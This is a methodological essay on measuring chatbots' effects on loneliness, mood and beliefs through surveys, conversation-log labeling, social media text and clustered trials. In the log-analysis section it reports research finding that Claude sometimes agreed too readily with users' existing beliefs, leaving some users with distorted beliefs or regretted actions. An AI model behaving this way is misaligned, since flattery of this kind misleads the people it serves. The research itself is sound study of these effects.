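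Panel surveys need to ask people about their own chatbot use. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 members of its standing American panel in June 2026, and *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans believe chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. This is useful information about public opinion, but respondents who have never used a chatbot this way can only guess at the effects.

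After the first survey, the wording of the questions should stay the same. Between their two surveys, the Character.AI researchers replaced a question about people's main reason for using the app with separate ratings for each reason. The new version was better, but they could no longer measure directly how much companionship use had changed.

A single national panel would struggle to detect a very small effect. If 1,000 members of a panel of 20,000 start using chatbots in a year, researchers could detect an average change in well-being of about 0.07 standard deviations (SD). Detecting a change of 0.03 SD would take about 5,200 new users and a much larger group whose use stayed the same. Panels in several countries could reach that number by combining their data if they agreed to ask the same questions.

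In rich countries, many of the people who will ever use a text chatbot have already started. The better opportunity may be whatever they adopt next, such as an always-on spoken companion or an agent that handles their messages to friends. If researchers start asking panel members about these products while only a few percent have them, they will have at least one earlier set of answers from nearly every member who adopts one later.

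## What conversation logs can show

Chatbot companies store their users' conversations, at least for a while, so they can measure use without relying on users' memories. They can also have a language model read millions of conversations and flag those that suggest loneliness, crisis or delusion. Such analyses have found that emotional conversations are a small share of chatbot use and that signs of crisis are rare, although on ChatGPT a rare sign can still involve a million people a week. The analyses are much weaker evidence about whether chatbots make people feel worse, because labeling mistakes, new users or new uses can make flagged conversations more common without any change in how people feel.

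### How companies label conversations that nobody reads

OpenAI and Anthropic follow similar steps. They sample conversations and have a language model label each one using written instructions, for example to decide whether the user is expressing affection for the chatbot. The researchers see only totals. People then label some conversations, usually ones that users have agreed to share, and compare their labels with the model's.

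In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for a model to apply 25 labels to conversations. Five labels cover broad themes in a whole conversation: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 cover specific behaviors, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user "honey". The model checks for a behavior only if it has found a related theme, which saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content.

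One version of the method counts a conversation as emotional if any message triggers a label, so long conversations are more likely to be counted by mistake. If the model wrongly flags 1 message in 1,000, it will wrongly flag about 0.5 percent of conversations with 5 messages but almost 10 percent of those with 100. The people who talk to a chatbot longest would then look the most emotional even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues noted this bias and ran a separate analysis that adjusted for it. For ordinary ChatGPT use, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

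Anthropic's tool, Clio, also groups similar conversations and has a model describe each group. Researchers can learn, without seeing what any one user wrote, that a group of users had Claude write their messages to romantic partners.

People often disagree about how to label a message, which limits how accurately a model can do it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a Gemini model to label 391,000 messages from people who had experienced delusional spirals or other harm. The researchers compared its labels with 560 of their own using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model scored 0.57, while the researchers' agreement with each other, on a similar measure, was only 0.61.

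### What the main analyses found

Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, focusing on people who talked to it aloud in Advanced Voice Mode. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. Power users triggered every emotional label more often, some more than twice as often.

Even among power users, emotional use was concentrated in a few accounts. The researchers looked at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. For most labels, the majority never triggered the label or did so in under 1 percent of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations.

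The researchers also received 4,076 survey replies and could compare about 400 people's answers with the labels. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support. This suggests that the labels measure something real, but the survey mainly asked how people saw ChatGPT rather than how they felt.

Comparisons between kinds of use can mislead. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most labels were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial published with that analysis, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users didn't clearly show more emotional cues. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

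Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covered about 4.5 million conversations. It counted a conversation as emotional if the user wanted personal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship or romantic roleplay, and left out requests to write stories and other content. Most emotional conversations concerned advice or coaching, while companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations. Anthropic notes that a conversation about trouble at work could include advice about a colleague, career coaching and signs of burnout, so the categories overlap.

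*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,499,397 Claude conversations from December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. A small model first screened out conversations where this was unlikely, such as most coding help, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe".

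OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of a mental health emergency or of emotional reliance on ChatGPT in a given week.

| Source | Sign | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Emotional conversation | 2.9% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 300 conversations |
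| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Severe potential for distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 conversations |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Severe potential for distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 conversations |
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
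| OpenAI | Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 percent was about 560,000 people and 0.15 percent about 1.2 million. Some of them would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and the figures can't show how many. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer estimates, though it has since worked on recognizing risks of self-harm and violence that become clear only over time.

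Rates per conversation and rates per user aren't comparable. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week. A rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs then means 1 in 130 people a week if each such conversation involves a different person, but 1 in 1,300 people if those affected have ten each. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they can't tell which is closer to the truth.

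Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They think the true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot. But they had tested these labels on only a handful of real examples.

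### Why sentiment is different from mood

Anthropic's 2025 study also measured sentiment, how positive or negative people's words are. A model rated it on a five-step scale from −1 to +1, and the researchers compared people's first three messages with their last three. In conversations about advice, coaching, counseling and companionship, people's words were slightly more positive at the end than at the start. Anthropic found the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but cautioned that it had measured language in single conversations, not emotional states.

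Sentiment could rise even if these conversations had no effect on mood. Suppose a woman angrily describes how her landlord kept her deposit, and ten minutes later asks for help wording a letter. Her messages have gone from negative to neutral, though she may be as angry as before. Anthropic mentions this possibility in a footnote. People also tend to end a conversation once they have what they wanted, often with a thank-you. The analysis included only conversations with at least six messages from the user, so it missed people who gave up in frustration after two or three.

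Some people feel better by the end of a conversation, but they might have felt better anyway, because people often turn to a chatbot when they feel low, and low moods tend to pass. Others may match the chatbot's cheerful tone without feeling better, as Facebook users may have matched the tone of the posts they read.

Over several months, sentiment can also fall while mood improves. Imagine a man who writes to a chatbot on his 10 bad days each month, with an average sentiment of −0.5, and on 10 good days, with an average of +0.5. His overall average is 0. Then his life improves. He now has only 5 bad days a month, and he writes only on those. His average sentiment falls to −0.5, so to the company his mood appears to have worsened.

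Users' ratings are also an unreliable guide to harm. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. The share was below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, but this is partly because the model used expressions of regret to identify those cases.

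A company could test how well sentiment tracks mood by asking a random sample of users how they feel before a conversation, right after it and the next day. Existing evidence is limited. In the trial published with Phang and colleagues' analysis, people who were lonelier at the start later had more emotional conversations. So the labels partly reflect who is lonely, but they may still be poor at detecting when a person becomes lonelier.

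### When half the flags are false

Suppose a company labels a million conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 shows signs of delusion. The labeling model flags 90 percent of these (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99.9 percent of the rest unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 900 conversations correctly and 999 incorrectly. More than half of its flags are false because conversations with signs of delusion are so rare.

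| | Real cases flagged | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Specificity slips to 99.8% | 900 | 1,998 | 2,898 |
| Real cases double | 1,800 | 998 | 2,798 |

If specificity falls by 0.1 percentage points after a model update, flags rise by 53 percent even if users haven't changed. If delusions become twice as common, flags rise by 47 percent. A company that tracked only the total number of flags could easily mistake a small labeling problem for a mental health emergency, or an emergency for a labeling problem.

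OpenAI acknowledges the problem, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, and warns that small changes in method can change its figures considerably. Overcounting can also be severe for more common signs. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model labeled 12.8 percent of 2,977 British police logs as showing signs of substance misuse. After reviewing a sample of the labels, the researchers lowered the estimate to 5.0 percent.

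Specificity can change when the company replaces the labeling model or updates the chatbot. If a new chatbot is warmer, the labeling model may mislabel its pleasantries as signs of an intimate relationship. The model can also make errors when users do something its instructions don't cover. Sharma and colleagues looked for people who treated Claude as an authority over them, but the model also flagged people who made Claude call them "Master". This reversed relationship was the second most common kind in the groups they examined.

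If the company knows how often the labeling model is wrong, it can correct the total with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Before specificity falls, the flagged rate is 0.1899 percent and the formula correctly gives 0.1 percent. Afterward, the flagged rate is 0.2898 percent, and a company that still assumes 99.9 percent specificity would estimate 0.21 percent, more than twice the true rate. The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity stay constant, an assumption that *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own analysis.

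Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of human labeling. To tell a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent, people would have to check about 23,500 conversations without delusions from before the update and as many from after it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) reports the same difficulty with rare rule-breaking posts, where uncertainty about the false-positive rate accounts for most of the error in the corrected estimate.

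Sharma and colleagues checked far fewer conversations. One person rated 50 on seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. That agreement is decent, but it doesn't show how many of the severe ratings are right. About 1 percent of the conversations that passed the screening got a severe rating for distorted beliefs. If Claude wrongly gave that rating to 0.5 percent of screened conversations, about half of those ratings would be false. Even if it made no such mistake in the 50 conversations, the true error rate could be as high as 6 percent. The screening could also make the figures too low, since in a separate test it removed about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues say their figures aren't high-precision estimates.

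Reading flagged conversations is a check that takes less work. In the example, 47 percent of flags are correct at first. That share falls to 31 percent if specificity drops and rises to 64 percent if real cases double. Reading 200 flagged conversations from before the update and 200 from after would usually be enough to tell which had happened. People would have to consent to having their conversations read, and those who consent may write differently from those who don't. This check also can't reveal a fall in sensitivity, because missed cases are scattered among nearly a million unflagged conversations.

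Companies should also keep a fixed set of old conversations, with users' permission, and label it again whenever they change the labeling model. Any difference in the results must then come from the labeling. This wouldn't detect problems that arise when the chatbot or its users start writing differently, so companies would still need to check new conversations.

### When the users or their reasons change

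Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. They found that the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

The same model labeled every month's conversations, so a change in the labeling model can't explain the rise. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued for months, and an effect of the new models alone should have appeared more abruptly.

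A change in what people rate could produce the same trend. Suppose users rate 900 technical conversations and 100 personal ones each month, and 20 of the personal ones have disempowerment potential. That is 2 percent of the total. If a better model makes fewer coding mistakes and people rate only 450 technical conversations, the same 20 are 3.6 percent of the total. Sharma and colleagues found that the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, such as relationships, so a shift between topics can't be the whole explanation. But within a topic, people may have stopped reporting simple errors or become more willing to discuss their troubles. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

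ChatGPT's users and their reasons for using it have changed a great deal. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, analysed OpenAI data based on a million consumer requests a month. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of requests related to work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent. The share from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2 to 51.8 percent, and the share from adults under 25 fell from 39.3 to 30.6 percent. The share for programming, math and data analysis fell from 13.5 to 4.6 percent, but the data exclude OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and many programmers may have switched to it.

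Such changes can look like a change in mood. If a constant 4 percent of personal requests and 0.5 percent of work requests contained emotional cues, the fall in the share of work requests would by itself have raised the overall rate from 2.2 to 2.9 percent, an increase of nearly a third.

Researchers can remove this effect by calculating the rate separately for each kind of user and request, then combining the rates using the same weights every month. In the example, the adjusted rate would stay flat. This works only if the categories are detailed enough. If "personal requests" once meant mostly recipes and now includes more talk about divorce, the adjusted rate will rise even if people discussing divorce are no more distressed than before.

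Logs are more informative when they follow the same accounts over time. Phang and colleagues calculated how the share of emotional conversations changed for each power user with at least 14 days of use. The share stayed level or fell for most people and rose for a small group. Some of the falls may have been a return to normal, because people entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy ChatGPT use. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rises came from ChatGPT or from events in people's lives.

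### Where logs are most useful

Logs are the best available way to measure exposure. People report their own chatbot use inaccurately and can't be expected to report a slant they haven't noticed. In the covert persuasion trial, Velez and colleagues needed the conversation logs to estimate the effect on people who had encountered the arguments.

Logs also help researchers **find rare cases**. A random sample of 2,000 Claude conversations would contain one or two with severe potential for distorted beliefs, while Sharma and colleagues' sample contained about 1,100. They examined groups of these conversations, along with moderate cases, and found that Claude rarely invented false information. More often, it agreed too readily with what the user already believed, commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. This suggests asking people how sure they are that they know why a partner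 or colleague behaved as they did, which a survey about news and politics would miss.

Finally, logs can **provide outcome data for a randomized rollout**. Sentiment is still an imperfect measure of mood, but random assignment should make users' tendency to begin with a complaint and end with a thank-you similar in both groups.

False flags increase the number of people such a study needs, but it remains practical. Suppose a new model raises the rate of delusions by 10 percent, from 1 to 1.1 per 1,000, and the company labels one conversation per person. The study would need about 1.6 million people in each group with perfect labels, and about 3.8 million in each with the labeling model in the example, which is still a small fraction of ChatGPT's weekly users.

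The comparison could still be wrong if the labeling model makes more mistakes with one version than the other, as it might if one chatbot is warmer. The company can have the model judge only the user's messages, but users may respond to a warmer chatbot by becoming warmer themselves. Correcting for labeling errors in each group separately may leave too much uncertainty to be useful. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for two versions in its own evaluation, the difference could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. People therefore need to check labels from both groups without knowing which version each user had.

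The company should also count people rather than conversations. If the new model attracts enough extra small talk to raise the number of conversations by 20 percent, the share with signs of distress will fall by a sixth even though just as many people are distressed. If unhappy users leave for a rival chatbot, their distress disappears from the logs, so the company would still need a survey that reaches them.

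## Effects that reach people who do not use chatbots

A company's logs cover only its own users, but a chatbot can also affect people who have never used one. A user may repeat its claims at dinner, pick up words it uses often, or post its text online, where strangers read it. If he takes a question to the chatbot instead of to a friend, he and the friend talk less. If enough people leave an online forum for chatbots, those who stay have fewer people to talk to.

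Such effects can be tiny for each person and still add up. Suppose a chatbot makes a user lonelier by 0.10 SD and makes each of her five closest friends, who don't use chatbots, lonelier by 0.02 SD. The friends' combined increase equals hers, so a study that surveyed only users would miss half the harm.

### How spillover biases a comparison

Interference, or spillover, can bias a comparison of users and non-users in either direction. Imagine that Maya starts using a chatbot and her friend Tom doesn't, but her use affects him too. Researchers who compare the two get

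measured difference = effect on Maya − effect on Tom

The table gives four possible outcomes, in points on a loneliness scale. Tom misses Maya's calls in all of them.

| What the chatbot does for Maya | Change for Maya | Change for Tom | Measured difference | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her lonelier than Tom | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Leaves her as lonely as Tom | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
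| Exactly replaces the calls | 0 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Cheers her up | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the comparison is biased toward zero. Bias in this direction is probably the most common, especially for beliefs. If a chatbot convinces Maya that nuclear power is safe and she convinces Tom, who doesn't use chatbots, their opinions stay close together and the comparison shows little or no effect.

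The bias can also go the other way. In the third row, the chatbot appears to reduce loneliness although it helped nobody. In the last row, it did help Maya, but the comparison makes the benefit look twice as large as it was and doesn't show that the two friends are no better off on average.

Most recruited trials avoid this bias because their participants are strangers scattered across a country. But these trials don't measure effects on the participants' friends. When Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI, the participants saw other people more, but the researchers did not survey those other people. Both groups in such a trial also live in a society where chatbots are widely used, so any effect this has on everyone cancels out when researchers compare the groups.

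### Social media posts as a measure of mood

Public posts might offer a way to track a whole population, since both chatbot users and non-users write them. The Hedonometer, for example, is a website that charts how happy the language on Twitter is. People rated about 10,000 common words from sad to happy, and the site averages the ratings of the words in each day's tweets.

Estimating a county's well-being by scoring its tweets against a word list can give the wrong answer. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared more than a billion tweets with 1.73 million survey responses from 1,208 American counties. Counties whose tweets scored as happier on one word list tended to have less satisfied residents (a correlation of −0.27). The correlation for a second popular list of positive words was −0.21. Much of the error came from a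 few very common words, such as "lol", "love" and "good", which people used more in poorer and less happy counties. Removing 15 words from the Hedonometer's list changed its correlation with surveyed happiness from −0.07 to 0.16.

Models that learn from examples did better. The best one, trained directly on the tweets and survey answers, had correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 with the survey measures. However, most of the correlations shrank considerably after adjustment for income and education. The tweets may have mainly reflected how prosperous a county was, which would be little help in detecting year-to-year changes in mood.

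In *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021) compared changes in emotion over time in 1.5 billion British tweets and in a weekly survey of about 2,000 people. They registered their predictions before the last part of the data existed. In that last part, the share of tweets with sad words had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who said they were sad. For happiness, a list of positive words did not track the survey (0.04), but a trained model tracked it fairly well (0.55). The same kind of model tracked fear closely at first (0.79) and then much less well (0.30).

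Correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 are respectable, similar to those Garcia and colleagues found between weekly election polls. But the study covered the start of the pandemic, when feelings changed a great deal, and a fall of 0.03 SD would be far harder to detect. The random error in a single week's survey of 2,000 people is about 0.02 SD, so comparing the tweets with the survey could not confirm that the tweets reflected such a small change.

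Sad tweets were much more likely than others to mention a third person. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people partly report the feelings of those around them. This would help explain how tweets could track the population's mood even though Twitter users aren't typical of the population. If so, posts might even reflect some of the effects of chatbots on people who use neither Twitter nor chatbots.

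Results also depend on the choice of measure. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025) scored tweets for happiness, and about 60 percent of the variation in its scores was unrelated to another index of how positive tweets were. In *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026), Iacus, Porro and Qi extended the index to 61 countries and found that its agreement with national surveys differed across mental, physical and spiritual well-being. Measures of attitudes may be even noisier. In *Spatiotemporal variations of public opinion on social distancing in the Netherlands*, support rose over 20 weeks in both tweets and a survey, but it varied more from week to week in the tweets.

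### When AI writes the posts

All of these measures assume that a person chose the words, which is less and less true. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of webpages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, and that the share has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share at only 10 percent of English-language pages in July.

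Both studies used the same open detector. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, added a second detector for English, and corrected for pages the detectors missed or wrongly flagged. The two studies therefore measured somewhat different things, and the gap between their estimates shows how uncertain any single figure is. Old pages also lower both estimates. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third.

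The share of AI-written text varies widely between social media platforms. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly a million LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. The detector classed 23 percent as AI-generated, but it also misclassified 6.6 percent of posts from before ChatGPT existed. Correcting for these false positives puts the AI-generated share at about 18 percent, or more if the detector also misses some AI text. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that the detection company Pangram flagged 41 percent of LinkedIn posts over 250 words, while 98 percent of replies on Reddit were human-written. According to PPC Land, Pangram's data came from people who had installed its browser extension and agreed to share what it scanned, so the data may not represent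 what most people see.

AI-generated text can change the mood measured from online text even if nobody feels any different. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that about 35 percent of new websites in mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Those sites had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other new sites. If AI's share of new sites rose from zero to 35 percent and people kept writing as before, the average score for new sites would rise from 0.34 to 0.47.

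Far smaller changes would mislead a study of small effects. If AI-written posts are 0.3 SD more positive than human ones, and their share grows from 10 to 20 percent, the average post becomes 0.03 SD more positive.

Researchers can't correct for AI writing by subtracting a fixed amount. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues found that posts with more AI writing were very slightly less positive than the same author's other posts. This may differ from Dolezal and colleagues' result because they compared different websites, and AI-written sites may more often be advertisements, which are cheerful whoever writes them. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) found that machine-written comments on Reddit were warmer and gave others more praise and status. They found very little machine-written text in forums about suicide and mental health, so those forums may have remained a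 better source for longer, though the data end in 2024.

Removing AI text before measuring mood only partly solves the problem. Detectors need a fairly long passage, and Wu and colleagues excluded posts under 50 words, a cutoff that would rule out most tweets. An edited post may also express real feelings. If a grieving man asks a chatbot to polish a message about his father, deleting the message removes a sad person from the data, and keeping it may make him sound calmer than he is. A better check is to survey, every few months, a sample of the people who post and see whether the relationship between their words and their answers has changed.

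### Chatbot words in human speech

Speech is harder to contaminate than writing, because people can't paste a chatbot's reply into an unscripted conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, using software to exclude those that sounded scripted. They looked for words that ChatGPT used unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase".

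For each word, the researchers built a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other words whose popularity had risen and fallen in the same way before ChatGPT's release. The mix estimates how popular the word would have been without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more episodes than expected 13 to 18 months after the release (interval 22 to 63 percent). The increase was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, and there was no increase in sports podcasts.

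Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, so the rise of "delve" is harder to dismiss as a passing fashion. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates for ChatGPT, well before the real one, they found no such pattern. By the end of the data, "delve" had fallen below its expected level, perhaps because people had learned to associate it with AI or because newer models used it less. Other words, including "meticulous", stayed popular.

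Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, people described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent.

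The experiment shows that a chatbot can lead users to adopt its words, at least for a few minutes. The podcast analysis is good evidence that ChatGPT's release changed speech, though it assumes that the comparison words show how usage would have changed without ChatGPT. Neither shows that the words spread to non-users. Nobody knows which podcast speakers used ChatGPT, and they may all have learned "delve" from it directly. Researchers could test this cheaply by adding a second round to the game, in which each participant plays with someone who has never used the chatbot. If the newcomers also started saying "mug", the word would have spread from one human to another.

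### Fewer questions on public forums

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, and anyone can read the answers. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that the number of questions with an accepted answer was 26 percent lower in the period after ChatGPT's release than in the period before. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the drop, because the site may already have been declining, or programmers may have had less work.

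*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. It estimates that ChatGPT reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16 percent. This is much stronger evidence of causation than a decline on Stack Overflow alone, because a general loss of interest in forums should have affected the other sites too. The estimate still assumes that all the sites would have followed parallel trends without ChatGPT, which is less certain for programmers in countries with different economies.

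In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million questions and found that easy questions on common subjects disappeared first. A beginner who doesn't use chatbots may therefore find fewer recent answers at her level and fewer other beginners to talk to.

None of this shows that anyone became lonelier. People went to Stack Overflow mainly for answers, and a forum that people visit for conversation may decline less. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), Burtch and colleagues found that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit. To learn how a decline affects the members who stay, researchers would have to survey a forum's members before and after others leave.

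### Whether people are becoming more alike

A billion people who consult a few similar models might come to write and think more alike. There is experimental evidence for the effect on writing. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that AI help made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less diverse.

Dolezal and colleagues looked for the same pattern online. They found that AI-written websites were 33 percent more similar to each other in meaning than human-written ones were. Websites overall were also more similar in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). But the data cover only 33 months, and AI text increased throughout, so anything else that changed steadily over that period could have produced the correlation. They found no significant evidence that writing style had become more uniform,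 although 83 percent of the Americans they surveyed believed it had.

These studies measured texts, and people who write similar texts may not hold similar opinions. Two people might use the same chatbot to write similar posts for opposite sides of a debate. To test whether opinions converge, researchers would have to randomly assign access to a chatbot and compare the spread of opinions in each group. They should also compare how much people agree with their neighbors and with strangers, because if people in each town favor a different chatbot, opinions could become more alike within towns while the country as a whole grows more divided.

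### Trials that survey people without chatbots

When researchers randomly assign whole schools, workplaces or regions, the comparison includes much of the spillover from users to non-users within each one. But it can't separate that spillover from the chatbot's direct effect on users.

A two-stage design can measure the effects of chatbots on people who do not use them. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) credits the design to Hudgens and Halloran. Researchers first randomly decide what share of each school will get the chatbot, for example none, half or all. They then randomly choose which pupils get it in the half-treated schools.

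Suppose average loneliness on a 100-point scale is 40 in schools without the chatbot. In schools where half the pupils have the chatbot, it is 43 among those pupils and 41 among their classmates. Comparing the two groups within these schools gives an effect of 2 points. Comparing each group with the schools without the chatbot shows that the chatbot raised its users' loneliness by 3 points and their classmates' by 1.

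Researchers who test more than one intermediate share, such as a quarter and three quarters, can also see whether the spillover grows steadily with the share. It may not if, for example, a class group chat survives losing a quarter of its members but collapses after losing half. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) suggests repeating such experiments over time to see how spillover develops.

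The main drawback is the cost of clustering. As an example, assume that:

- the chatbot makes classmates who don't have it lonelier by 0.05 SD
- 2 percent of the variation in loneliness lies between schools
- researchers survey 100 pupils in each school and have no baseline data

Researchers compare the 50 pupils without the chatbot in each half-treated school with all 100 pupils in each school where nobody has it. The variance of a school's average is 0.02 + 0.98 ÷ 50, or 0.0396, in the half-treated schools and 0.02 + 0.98 ÷ 100, or 0.0298, in the others. For 80 percent power, the number of schools of each kind must be

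7.85 × (0.0396 + 0.0298) ÷ 0.05² = 218

The trial therefore needs 436 schools and about 43,600 pupils, compared with about 12,600 people without clustering. Baseline surveys that explained half the variation, both between and within schools, would halve the number of schools. The trial would need about 1,200 schools to detect a spillover of 0.03 SD without baseline data.

With the same 218 schools, in which half the pupils have the chatbot, researchers could detect a difference of about 0.04 SD between pupils with and without it, assuming that the difference is the same in every school. This comparison is more precise because whatever makes one school lonelier than another affects both groups in it. Effects on non-users are therefore harder to measure than effects of the same size on users, and they are probably smaller too.

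Economists have accepted these drawbacks when spillover was central to their question. If a program helps one jobseeker find work, for example, she may take a job that another would have got. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) cites a clustered experiment on this kind of displacement and a two-stage experiment on school choice in India.

Since most pupils can already use a chatbot, researchers could instead study a new product that few people own, such as a voice companion, or pay groups of people to stop using chatbots together. For example, they might ask everyone in half of a university's residence halls to give up AI for a month. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people gave up AI individually, while their friends could still ask ChatGPT their own questions. If a whole hall stopped, residents would have more reason to go to each other with questions, and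 the effect on loneliness could be larger.

It would be cheaper to assign individuals, as most trials do, and also survey a few friends named by each participant. Detecting a 0.02 SD change in friends' loneliness would take about 39,000 friends per group without baseline data, but a smaller study could still rule out large effects. Researchers would have to collect the names before assigning anyone, since a chatbot might change whom people think of as friends.

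All of these designs work best when there is little contact between groups. *Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (2023) notes that the two-stage design gives inaccurate estimates when the groups aren't isolated. If pupils with the chatbot also affect friends at a comparison school, the difference between the schools shrinks, as it did between Maya and Tom. Schools in separate towns may be isolated enough for a study of loneliness, but they are much less isolated for a study of beliefs, because a claim that a chatbot makes to a pupil in one town can appear in a video that pupils in other towns watch the next day.

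## Who could run a measurement that others would believe

An AI company can randomly assign model versions to millions of people, but readers have reason to doubt a company's report that its own product is harmless. University researchers are easier to believe, but they can rarely run an experiment that large. No institution now has both the access and the independence needed for a credible measurement, so several would have to share the work.

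### What a believable study needs

Someone must be able to randomly assign people to different versions of the chatbot. Outcomes must be measured outside the product, through surveys or health records that also cover people who have stopped using it. Detecting a fall of 0.03 SD requires 17,400 people in each group, or about half that with a good baseline survey. The analysts must be free to publish even uninteresting results, and ideally have no stake in the outcome.

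Nobody who could run the measurement is entirely without a stake in the result. An academic gets more attention for an alarming result than for a null one, and a regulator may want to justify a rule it has already written. But neither would lose customers over the result, as a chatbot company might.

| Who measures | Assigns versions at random | Outcomes from outside the product | Enough people | Free to publish | No stake in the answer |
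|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company alone | Yes | Possible, but rare | Yes | Yes, or to stay silent | No |
| Company with academics | If the company agrees | Yes | Yes | Depends on the contract | Partly |
| Independent academics | Only on their own service or in volunteers' browsers | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Mostly |
| Statistical or health agency | No | Yes | Partly | Usually | Mostly |
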